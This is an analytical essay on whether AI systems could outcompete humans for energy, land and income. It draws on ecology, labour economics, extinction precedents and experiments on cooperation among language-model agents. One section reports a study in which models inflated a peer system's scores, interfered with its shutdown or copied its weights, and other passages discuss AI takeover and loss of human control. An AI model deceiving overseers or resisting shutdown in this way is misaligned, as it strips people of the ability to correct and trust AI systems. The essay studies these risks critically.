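AI systems that paid for their own electricity and repairs would buy things that people also need. Even systems that stay under their owners' control use power, land and money that could go to something else. Whether this could threaten human survival, rather than only raise prices, depends on how much the needs of AI systems and people overlap and on who owns the resources.

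### Competitive exclusion

According to the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two species whose numbers depend on the same scarce resource in the same way can't coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, together in tubes with a steady supply of food. One species did better at first, but the other recovered and eventually drove it to extinction. When Gause changed the food and water, the losing species could survive. It could also live alongside a third species that fed mostly at the bottom of the tube. Those two had different niches, meaning they lived off different resources or in different conditions.

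Outside the laboratory, exclusion happens less often than the principle suggests. Many species of plankton share the same patch of open sea, although they all live on sunlight and a few dissolved minerals. One explanation is that conditions change before any species has time to displace the others.

The standard model of such competition is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For humans and AI systems they would be

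dH/dt = r₁H × (1 − (H + aA) / K₁)

dA/dt = r₂A × (1 − (A + bH) / K₂)

H is the number of humans, A is the number of AI systems, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers of humans and AI systems that the environment could support if the other population were absent. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when resources are plentiful. The coefficient a measures how much of what humans need is used up by one AI system, compared with one extra human. If a is 0.5, two AI systems use up as much as one extra human would. The coefficient b measures the effect of humans on AI in the same way.

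Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5. The populations stop changing when H + 0.5A = 100 and A + 0.5H = 100, which gives about 67 of each. Both persist, but there are a third fewer humans than there would be without AI.

If AI's effect on humans rises to 1.5 and the reverse effect stays at 0.5, humans decline to zero and AI settles at 100. A full population of 100 AI systems takes up as much room as 150 humans, which is more than the environment can support, so human numbers fall. Even a few AI systems can multiply alongside a full population of 100 humans, because those humans take up only half of AI's room.

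In general, humans disappear from this model if a × K₂ is greater than K₁ and b × K₁ is less than K₂. A small coefficient therefore doesn't protect humans against a very large AI population. With both coefficients back at 0.5, AI would still exclude humans if its carrying capacity were 300. If both coefficients were 1.5 and both capacities 100, whichever population got a big enough head start would exclude the other.

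These numbers are invented, and I know of no estimate of a or b for real humans and AI systems. The model also treats these values as fixed, but AI still depends on human industry, so a fall in the human population would lower AI's carrying capacity. People can also change the coefficients, for example by building power stations or restricting where data centres can go. A coefficient could also be negative, meaning that one population helps the other grow.

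### Speed and copying

Hendrycks compares humans and AI in speed, learning, cooperation and reproduction, and expects AI to far surpass humans in all four. Processors operate a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, each second would give an AI system the equivalent of 11 days to think. A person can maintain 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while AI systems might maintain thousands or millions. A human generation takes nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing, and a child shares only half of each parent's genome. An AI system could copy itself perfectly any number of times, or alter itself within hours.

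The speed comparison is misleading because it is based on a component rather than the whole system. A large language model performs billions of calculations for each token, and current models typically generate tens or hundreds of tokens a second. That is much faster than anyone can type, but far less than a million times faster.

Hardware also limits copying. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. If the frontier agents all worked around the clock, they would work as many hours as roughly 140–720 million people with 40-hour weeks, compared with a global workforce of about 3.6 billion.

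Hendrycks calls this a comparison of fitness, but most of it concerns ability, which doesn't by itself produce more copies. Rapid copying also matters less than it seems to, because the growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the model's conditions for exclusion. Human survival in the model depends on how much AI takes from people, except where a head start matters and faster copying could decide the winner. Faster copying would also let AI reach its carrying capacity sooner, which in practice would leave people less time to notice a problem and agree on a response.

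### Electricity, food and land

Different resources currently limit the growth of AI and of the human population. Shortages of chips, grid connections and capital are mainly what limit AI. Human numbers depend on food, water, health and how many children people choose to have, and very little on the supply of electricity.

The amounts of energy involved are also very different. The figures for data centres below come from the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), and the world total comes from its *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to recent shocks* (2026). The figure for food assumes that 8.2 billion people each eat about 2,100 kilocalories a day, an average of about 100 watts per person.

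| | Energy per year (TWh) | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| Data centres, 2030 (projected) | 950 | 108 |
| Food eaten by humanity | 7,200 | 820 |
| World electricity, 2025 | 28,600 | 3,260 |

Data centres, many of which do work unrelated to AI, used 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, equal to about a fifteenth of the energy in the food that people ate. The IEA expects their share of electricity to reach about 3 per cent in 2030. If their consumption kept doubling every five years after that, it would match the energy in humanity's food in about 2045, but nobody can forecast that far ahead with any confidence. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But tasks such as generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text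 answer, and the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025.

The same land can produce either food or power. At average world yields, a hectare of wheat provides about 1.6 kilowatts of food energy, averaged over the year, which is enough to feed 16 people. Solar panels on the same hectare would average 50 kilowatts or more, enough to run a few dozen advanced AI processors. A landowner who cared only about rent would compare what the 16 people could pay for bread with what the processors' owners could pay for power. For now the two uses seldom conflict, because solar panels also work in deserts where little food grows.

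Total energy isn't the constraint either. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) puts human energy use at about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The true figure is closer to 0.01 per cent, since the world uses about 20 terawatts and receives roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight.

AI may also free up some energy for people. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the projected consumption of all data centres in 2030. But economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4 per cent, so it isn't yet clear whether the coefficient a is positive or negative for energy.

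### Disputes over power and water in 2026

Local shortages can arise long before global ones. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts between them, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* (2026). That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Running at that level all year, they would use about 440 TWh, not much less than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Many will presumably never be built. In the United States, developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired power stations. The IEA expects on-site gas plants, mostly in the US, to supply data centres with 15–27 gigawatts by 2030.

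Many communities oppose new data centres because of electricity prices and environmental damage. In dry areas, residents also object to the water that some centres evaporate for cooling. A new data centre can raise everyone's electricity bills where supply is tight, but where there is spare capacity it can lower them by spreading fixed costs over more sales.

Other causes have affected electricity prices more than data centres have this year. The IEA reports that average wholesale prices in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, after war in the Middle East disrupted gas supplies. In the United States, which has more data centres than any other country, wholesale prices stayed broadly stable. If AI were already pricing people out of electricity, we would expect US prices to have risen, although a national average can hide increases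 near clusters of data centres.

None of these disputes threatens anyone's survival, but the gas shock gives some idea of how a more serious conflict over energy might begin. It reduced electricity use in Pakistan and Bangladesh, which are more sensitive to the price of imported gas. If AI companies bid up the price of energy, the poorest buyers would likewise be the first to go without, even if the world had plenty overall.

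### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Most people pay for food and housing by working, so AI could threaten their livelihoods through the labour market even without an energy shortage. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than them at everything. He bases this on comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by specialising in whatever requires them to give up the least of what they could otherwise produce.

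In his example, one unit of computing lets an AI doctor provide $1,000 worth of care in an hour, while a human doctor provides $200 worth. But the same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so the human keeps the job even though the AI can provide five times as much care per hour.

In an American Enterprise Institute interview, *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek replies that the theory shows two parties can gain by trading, but does not show that either can earn enough from trade to live on.

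We can extend Smith's example to see why. In an hour, the doctor does as much work as a fifth of a unit of computing. If a unit rents for p dollars an hour, nobody needs to pay her more than p/5 an hour. At $2,000 a unit, this limit is $400, so it doesn't affect her. At $200 it is $40, and at $20 it is $4, or $32 for an eight-hour day. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine and could find work, but if food and rent cost $50 a day, she couldn't live on her pay. She also couldn't live on it if it stayed at $40 an hour, or $320 a day, while AI companies' bids for land and energy pushed her living costs above that.

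Smith expects the price of computing to go up, not down. A richer society would have more valuable uses for AI, so he thinks the cost of diverting it to routine work would rise without limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the same idea into a formal model, with a less encouraging result. The highest wage a worker can earn in the long run is

p × c

where p is the price of computing and c is the amount of computing needed to replicate the worker's most demanding task. In Smith's example, c is one fifth of a unit. As computing becomes abundant in Restrepo's basic model, p settles at a constant level. Wages therefore stop rising while the economy continues to grow, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero. If AI also does the research that improves technology, his equations imply that p and wages keep rising, though more slowly than output.

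The essay *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* objects that automating most of today's tasks wouldn't be enough to reduce labour's share to zero. Restrepo's result does require more, namely that machines can do all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. People could keep jobs in hospitality or the arts indefinitely.

Smith's reply also concerns only p, but better software can reduce c. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of replicating somebody's job fell that fast, a limit of $100 an hour would drop below $1 in under two years. Most jobs are much harder to automate than benchmark tasks, and Restrepo assumes that c eventually stops falling. Still, wages for a particular job could collapse even while computing remained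 expensive.

Restrepo shows that if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing things in the old way. But the proof fails if production also needs another scarce resource, such as land, because people in the zone would have to outbid AI's owners for it.

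### How scarce land could lower wages

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett considers what happens when land is scarce and AI can replace people in every kind of work. He uses a standard formula for output:

Y = T × L^α × K^β × W^γ

T is the level of technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and in a competitive market each equals its factor's share of income. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by n^(−γ), where γ is land's exponent.

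If land's share is 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital would halve wages, and a doubling of technology would cancel the loss. Scarce land alone therefore lowers wages slowly, unless land becomes a much larger part of the economy than this formula allows. A shortage of capital could lower them faster. If the number of AI workers grew a thousandfold before anyone could build more factories, and labour's share was 60 per cent, wages would fall by 94 per cent.

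Barnett expects technology to offset these pressures for years, but not for ever. If productivity grew by even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, which he considers physically implausible. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. The limit on productivity growth is good evidence about the very distant future, but it gives little support to a prediction for this century.

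His point about the floor under wages seems stronger to me. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die, labour would become scarce and pay would recover. When AI can do the same work, it relieves the shortage, and the floor falls to the cost of running an AI system. Ecologists have a similar rule that when species compete for a single resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins.

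The economist Robin Hanson described this process in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world where people can run copies of human minds on computers. Competition among the copies drives wages down to roughly the cost of running another copy. Biological humans can't live on such wages, so they retire and live off their investments.

### Horses and property

The working horse is the usual precedent for people losing their economic value. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. In his lecture slides *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance as horses had after tractors were introduced. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but as Smith explains, the city land and human care they needed became more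 valuable for other purposes. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them.

The comparison with horses leaves out property and politics, since people can own property, buy shares and vote for pensions. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because they can also get income from investments and other sources. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. But Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion about total income. Even if AI makes land scarcer, wages and returns to land together would still rise, and people own the land.

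That total does not show how a person who owns no land or shares would fare, so redistribution would matter a great deal, though it might be cheap. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger and workers receive only 5 per cent of the new income. A 10 per cent tax on the rest would pay everyone nearly the old average income, although that income would buy less if land and food had become more expensive. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns.

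Smith's 2026 repost of his essay concludes that the danger is AI using up the land and energy people need, rather than the loss of jobs. He wants laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that the US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. He also thinks most governments would step in before people starved, but his own historical examples are less reassuring. Large farms take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households short. In late nineteenth-century India, growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions. Indians had little say in the colonial government, and people without political power today might not be able to count on relief either.

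All of this assumes that humans go on owning AI. Korinek and Stiglitz describe what could happen if humans don't. At first, AI systems mainly consume things such as silicon, which people have little use for, and trade makes humanity richer. As AI systems multiply and improve, they compete with people for land and energy until most people can't afford them. Unless humans act to prevent it, they lose what Korinek and Stiglitz call a Malthusian race, after the economist Thomas Malthus, because human biology hardly changes while the same resources support more and more AI.

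Korinek and Stiglitz think humans might keep their property rights over slightly more intelligent AI by threatening to switch it off. If the gap became too large, they expect humans to have no more control than a two-year-old has over adults. The economy might then not need people even as customers. *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) presents a model in which a "machine-only" economy is feasible. This outcome would occur only if wages were low, people also lost their other income, and governments were unable or unwilling to help them.

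### Extinctions as precedents

Moravec claimed in *Robot* (1999) that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. His example was South America, once an island with its own marsupials. He wrote that after a land bridge formed, slightly more efficient mammals from the north eliminated nearly all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought robots in a completely free market would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space. But he also thought governments could tax robot industries to support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

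The fossil record doesn't fit this story well. The two continents joined about three million years ago, and the exchange of animals took millions of years, not thousands. Many southern mammals weren't marsupials, and some of these, including armadillos, porcupines and giant ground sloths, spread north and did well there. Several large southern predators seem to have disappeared before their supposed replacements arrived. Juan Carrillo and colleagues found in 2020 that southern mammals did suffer more extinctions than northern ones, but the effects of competition, new predators and a changing climate are hard to separate. More than 100 species of marsupial still live in the Americas.

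Neanderthals are a closer comparison, since they were intelligent and used tools. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe. Competition for game may have been the cause, but the Neanderthals were also few and scattered. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed with a mathematical model that modern humans could have replaced them through chance and continued migration from Africa, even if neither group had any advantage. There are far too many humans today for chance to eliminate them this way. The replacement was also incomplete, because the two groups interbred, and most people outside Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

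The extinction of mammoths, giant kangaroos and other large animals between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago is better evidence that a more capable species can eliminate others. The Americas and Australia lost between 70 and 90 per cent of their large mammal genera, in many cases after humans arrived. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, lost about a fifth. Climate probably contributed in some places.

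Humans mostly hunted these animals rather than competing with them for food, and could have wiped them out without intending to. If deaths exceed births by 2 per cent a year, a population halves every 35 years, a decline that hunters might barely notice in a lifetime. People also breed slowly, so a modest but lasting disadvantage could eventually drive them extinct too. Unlike mammoths, however, people count their own numbers and can act when they see a decline.

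Boudry prefers parasites as the precedent. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years somewhat milder strains had largely replaced it, because rabbits that survived longer passed the virus to more others. Even these strains killed most infected rabbits. The chytrid fungus has been far more destructive, apparently driving about 90 amphibian species to extinction. It can live on more tolerant species, so it continues to spread after a vulnerable one has died out, which makes it a closer parallel than the virus for AI that could manage without people.

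Hendrycks notes that tigers and gorillas now depend on humans for their survival, although both are much stronger than people. Gorillas don't compete with humans for food, but a different niche doesn't protect a species from another that can clear its forest. The gorillas' survival has depended on what people chose to do. Poaching and farming had reduced mountain gorillas to a few hundred by the 1980s, and after decades of protection there are more than 1,000.

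## Cooperation and merger between humans and AI

Natural selection also produces cooperation. Worker bees raise their sisters instead of breeding, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants outside it. If selection made AI systems cooperate with humans in this way, humans might be safe even alongside AI that could outcompete them. Hendrycks reviews the usual biological explanations of cooperation and expects the mechanisms they describe to lead AI systems to help one another rather than humans.

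### Kin selection and copies of the same model

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help others at its own expense. His condition, Hamilton's rule, is

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Roughly, r is the chance that both have inherited the same gene from a recent ancestor, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A gene that leads an animal to give up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more becomes more common, because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1. If the recipient were a first cousin, the gene would become rarer.

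Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so their relatedness can be close to 1. Suppose an AI system can give up enough computing power to run 10 copies of itself, and another system would then gain enough to run 12.

| Recipient | r | r × b, for a benefit of 12 | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 12 | more than 10 |
| Fine-tuned copy, 95% likely to keep the helping tendency | 0.95 | 11.4 | more than 10.5 |
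| Sibling (for comparison) | 0.5 | 6 | more than 20 |
| First cousin (for comparison) | 0.125 | 1.5 | more than 80 |
| Human | 0 | 0 | no benefit is enough |

Selection would favour this sacrifice for a copy, but not for a human, no matter how much the human gained. Hendrycks reaches the same conclusion, although he writes the inequality backwards. He points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

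The table assumes that copies inherit the tendency to help through their weights, and that a system with more computing power leaves more copies of those weights. Often neither is true. A company might run two copies of a model with different prompts, one encouraging the agent to share and the other to hoard. If people then reuse whichever prompt earned more, selection acts on the prompts, so the two agents count as unrelated despite having the same weights. The company also decides how many copies to run, so a copy that gives computing time to another helps spread their weights only if the company likes the result.

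Relatedness also depends on how common a variant already is. Helping spreads the variant only if the help goes to its carriers more often than to the average member of the population. More exactly,

r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

where Q is the chance that the recipient carries the variant and Q̄ is the variant's share of the whole population. The fine-tuned copy in the table has a relatedness of 0.95 only if the variant is rare elsewhere. If 90 per cent of all systems already carried it, r would fall to 0.5, the same as for siblings.

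Having identical weights isn't enough to make AI agents cooperate. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, GPT-4o agents that were short of food usually attacked their neighbour, which ran on the same model. Kin selection would have to act on such agents for many generations before anyone could expect them to spare their copies.

Hamilton's rule applies only to help that leaves the helper worse off overall. Dogs guard houses even though they aren't close kin to people, because people fed and bred the ones that did. Hendrycks is right that kinship won't protect humans from AI, but people can still favor helpful AI systems for as long as they control which ones are copied.

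### Reciprocity

Unrelated individuals can cooperate by returning favours, which biologists call direct reciprocity. In a simple model, an individual does better by helping a partner who would stop after one refusal if

w > c / b

where w is the chance of another encounter, c is the cost of giving help and b is the benefit of receiving it. In indirect reciprocity, third parties reward those who have a reputation for helping. Martin Nowak's review *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) gives the same condition for this case, with w replaced by the chance that others know an individual's reputation.

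Hendrycks expects both direct and indirect reciprocity to fail once AI is far more capable than people, because human help will be worth too little to it. Humans cooperate with each other but seldom with ravens, which have little to offer us. Suppose helping people uses 2 units of an AI system's resources and there is a 90 per cent chance of another encounter. The system then benefits from cooperating only if human help is worth more than about 2.2 units. If better machines reduce the value of that help to 2, the system gains nothing by cooperating, however often the two meet.

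Humans cooperate with at least one wild bird, the greater honeyguide. In parts of Africa, it leads people to wild bees' nests, and the people break the nests open and leave it the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that a traditional call used by honey-hunters in Mozambique raised the chance that a honeyguide would lead them, from about 33 to 66 per cent. The bird is useful to people more because it knows where the bees are than because it is intelligent. But the partnership has faded in areas where people buy sugar instead of gathering honey, as Hendrycks would predict.

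AI systems' need for a good reputation might protect humans for longer. An AI system that broke its agreements with people could lose the trust of other AI systems, even if people could do nothing about it. This would protect humans only if other AI systems took its treatment of humans as a sign of how it would treat AI systems. They might not, just as people don't usually distrust a neighbour for eating beef.

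### Group selection

Groups whose members help each other can outgrow other groups, even though selfish members do best within each group. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment in which selection between groups opposed selection within them. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, used two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and the green strain grew faster.

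His team mixed the strains in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and started the next 60 with two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining well. When they chose the surviving wells at random, green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an equal mixture, which looked yellow, both strains persisted.

Hendrycks doubts that selection between groups would favour mixed groups of humans and AI, because AI-only groups should do better unless the humans add something. He also warns that this kind of selection makes members kinder to each other and more hostile to outsiders, as in chimpanzees. AI systems that came to see each other as a group might therefore treat humans as a rival group.

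Some evidence suggests that people add less as AI improves. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped on tasks where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

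Rainey's experiment with bacteria suggests a way for people to stay in the group anyway. The red cells didn't make a well grow faster, but they survived because the researchers discarded wells that had lost them. A law requiring every company to have human directors might have a similar effect if it were enforced.

Selection between groups is also weak when groups are large. In a model that Nowak includes in his review, it favours helping if

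b / c > 1 + n / m

where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. With ten groups of up to ten members, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. With ten groups of up to 100, it must be more than 11 times the cost. AI agents that mix freely on the internet would form something close to one enormous group, so Hendrycks's hostile tribes are more likely to develop where companies or armies keep their agents apart.

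### Cooperation over generations of language-model agents

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether indirect reciprocity would develop among AI agents. Each society had 12 agents running on the same model. In every round, some agents could give part of their resources to a partner, who received double the amount. A donor got nothing directly in return but could see how its partner had recently treated others. At the end of each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

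After ten generations, societies running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher average resources than those on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those on GPT-4o. The researchers also let agents spend resources to reduce a partner's. This punishment made the Claude societies richer still but didn't help the others. Results also varied between runs with the same model, so a society's success depended partly on the strategies it happened to start with.

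Every agent in a society had the same weights, and the new agents inherited written advice. GPT-4o's poor results are therefore further evidence that copies of a model don't automatically cooperate.

In later experiments, described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by betraying its partner, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had cooperated. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and against well-known fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Strategies that did well in one phase had more players in the next.

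With the usual scores for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another round. In one tournament where the chance was 25 per cent, Gemini betrayed its partners almost constantly, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly. Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal. That tournament selected against the most trusting models, which people might otherwise have preferred as assistants.

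In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Richard Willis and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies as code, which let the researchers simulate much larger populations. They modelled users switching to more successful agents as cultural evolution. The populations often converged on outcomes that were bad for everyone, especially when they were large and cooperation brought only a small benefit. When told to put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones.

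Hendrycks also rejects the hope that smarter AI will automatically be more moral. That would require moral truths that reason can discover and that are good for humans, and AI systems would have to choose to act on them. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points to keep or put into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials, but o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, did so in only 20 per cent. This was one simple game, and o1 may have treated it as a puzzle about maximising its score, but the result counts against the idea that more reasoning makes AI more generous.

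The players in all these experiments were AI systems or fixed programs. The results show that AI agents can come to cooperate with each other under some conditions, but not that they would cooperate with people. If Hendrycks is right, AI systems that cooperated well with each other could be more dangerous to humans than ones that didn't.

### Whether models favour other AI systems

To favour its copies, an AI system would need some way to recognise them. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could identify their own writing more often than chance. The models also scored their own writing more highly than text that human judges considered equally good. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better, this bias grew roughly in proportion.

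In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues tested whether language models prefer machine writing in general. They asked models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers or films, with one item in each pair described by a person and the other by a language model. GPT-4 chose products with advertisements written by GPT-4 89 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred them 36 per cent of the time. If companies let AI systems choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write for themselves could be at a disadvantage. But the preference was for a style of writing, and a person could benefit from it by asking a chatbot to rewrite their advertisement.

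Protecting another AI system from shutdown would be a more direct form of favouritism. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues reported that models sometimes did this without being told to. Some inflated the other system's performance scores, interfered with its shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. The rates varied widely between models and situations. The scenarios were staged, so the objections to the shutdown tests apply here too, including that the models may have been role-playing.

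Such favouritism would matter to companies that use one AI system to supervise another, whatever its cause. But none of these studies followed models over generations, so they can't show whether selection is making the bias stronger.

### Mitochondria and other major transitions

Sometimes cooperation goes so far that separate organisms become one. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described such events as major transitions in evolution. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that they defined these transitions mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information. They added that entities that once replicated independently can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. Critics objected that their original list lacked unity. For example, it included the step from primate to human societies, which didn't merge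 free-living individuals into a larger one.

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, are the standard example of a merger. They descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another kind of microbe, an archaeon, well over a billion years ago. Rainey (2023) explains that the two then replicated as a unit, so natural selection acted on the pair. Biologists can trace both ancestors because mitochondrial genes resemble those of living bacteria, while the cell nucleus derives from the archaeon.

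The bacterium that became mitochondria lost most of its independence. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, and genes in the nucleus encode most of the thousand or more proteins they need. Mitochondria can't live outside a cell. Children get their mitochondria almost entirely from their mothers, so a mitochondrion's long-term future depends on whether the woman carrying it has daughters.

### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

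Rainey argues that humans and AI could form a unit of this kind. In the bacteria experiment, the researchers made two strains reproduce together before the strains had evolved a way to do so themselves. Rainey calls such an outside arrangement a scaffold. For humans and AI, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to a device for each child. Children would then inherit their parents' genes and an AI system shaped by years of interaction with their parents.

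Natural selection could act on these pairs if some led to more children than others and the children's pairs resembled their parents'. Rainey expects the partners to become more dependent on each other as a result, until they no longer need the law. He suggests that children should perhaps inherit the AI from only one parent, as they do mitochondria, to avoid conflict between two versions. He also worries that governments or religious groups could alter what the devices pass on.

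In 2023 Rainey called such a transition "imminently realizable", but it might well be slow and fragile. AI companies regularly send the same update to millions of devices, which would erase much of the difference between one family's AI and another's. Selection on human-AI pairs would also be only as fast as human reproduction. At 27 years per generation, a rare variant with a 10 per cent advantage could take about 2,000 years to make up half the population, while a leading AI model now goes out of date within a year or two.

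Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg put forward a different version in PNAS in 2025. Their article opens by describing a worldwide AI that doesn't replicate but becomes part of the institutions people rely on (reproduced in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the informational hub. Rainey and Hochberg point to AI's influence on people's choice of partner, education and career as early signs.

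Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is more cautious about this version. An AI that persists without reproducing can change which people have more children, but the human–AI pair has no offspring of its own. He thinks a full transition would require AI lineages that reproduce and form partnerships with people, or AI that parents reliably pass on to their children. He describes his analysis as speculative.

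Companies might make the transition sooner than families. Firms compete and vary, but they don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that they could if their routines, knowledge and decision-making methods became part of an AI system that people could copy to a new location, where it would recruit staff. Competition would then favour the firms that most reliably produced others like themselves, and those firms would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's instructions. Franchises already do something similar with operating manuals, and a firm can open a new branch in months.

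Thore Schönfeldt, whom Rainey credits with ideas about business structures, examines replicating organisations of this kind in more detail in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*. Schönfeldt considers it unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages would otherwise come under such selection.

Even if humans and AI evolved as a unit, they would not necessarily think as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, ranks human–AI relationships from occasional use of a tool to a shared system of memory and judgement that both sides can revise. A driver may depend on a navigation app, but the app is still an external aid. According to Shi, AI that organises information for people is common today, stable two-way routines are still emerging, and nobody has established the closest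 kind of integration.

### What each side would lose

If humans and AI merged, both would lose some independence. An AI lineage that could once copy itself freely would come to depend on its human partners' success in having children. People would eventually find it hard to live or raise children without AI. Rainey considers institutions that allow people to reproduce only together with particular AI systems.

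The partners in such a merger might not end up equal. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply energy in a subordinate role. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondria's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. But the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes Hochberg as saying that such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, since many past transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life.

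However, a merger can be stable without being good for its parts. Mitochondria are very successful in terms of evolutionary fitness, with vast numbers in almost every animal, but they have no preferences that the merger could frustrate. People do have preferences, so they could lose a great deal in a merger with AI even if their numbers grew.

### Szathmáry's warning of replacement

Szathmáry expects a worse outcome than a merger, and warns in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, mention that one of them helped create the theory of major transitions, as a reason to take their concern seriously. That expertise helps in judging what a transition would involve, but much less in judging how soon one might come.

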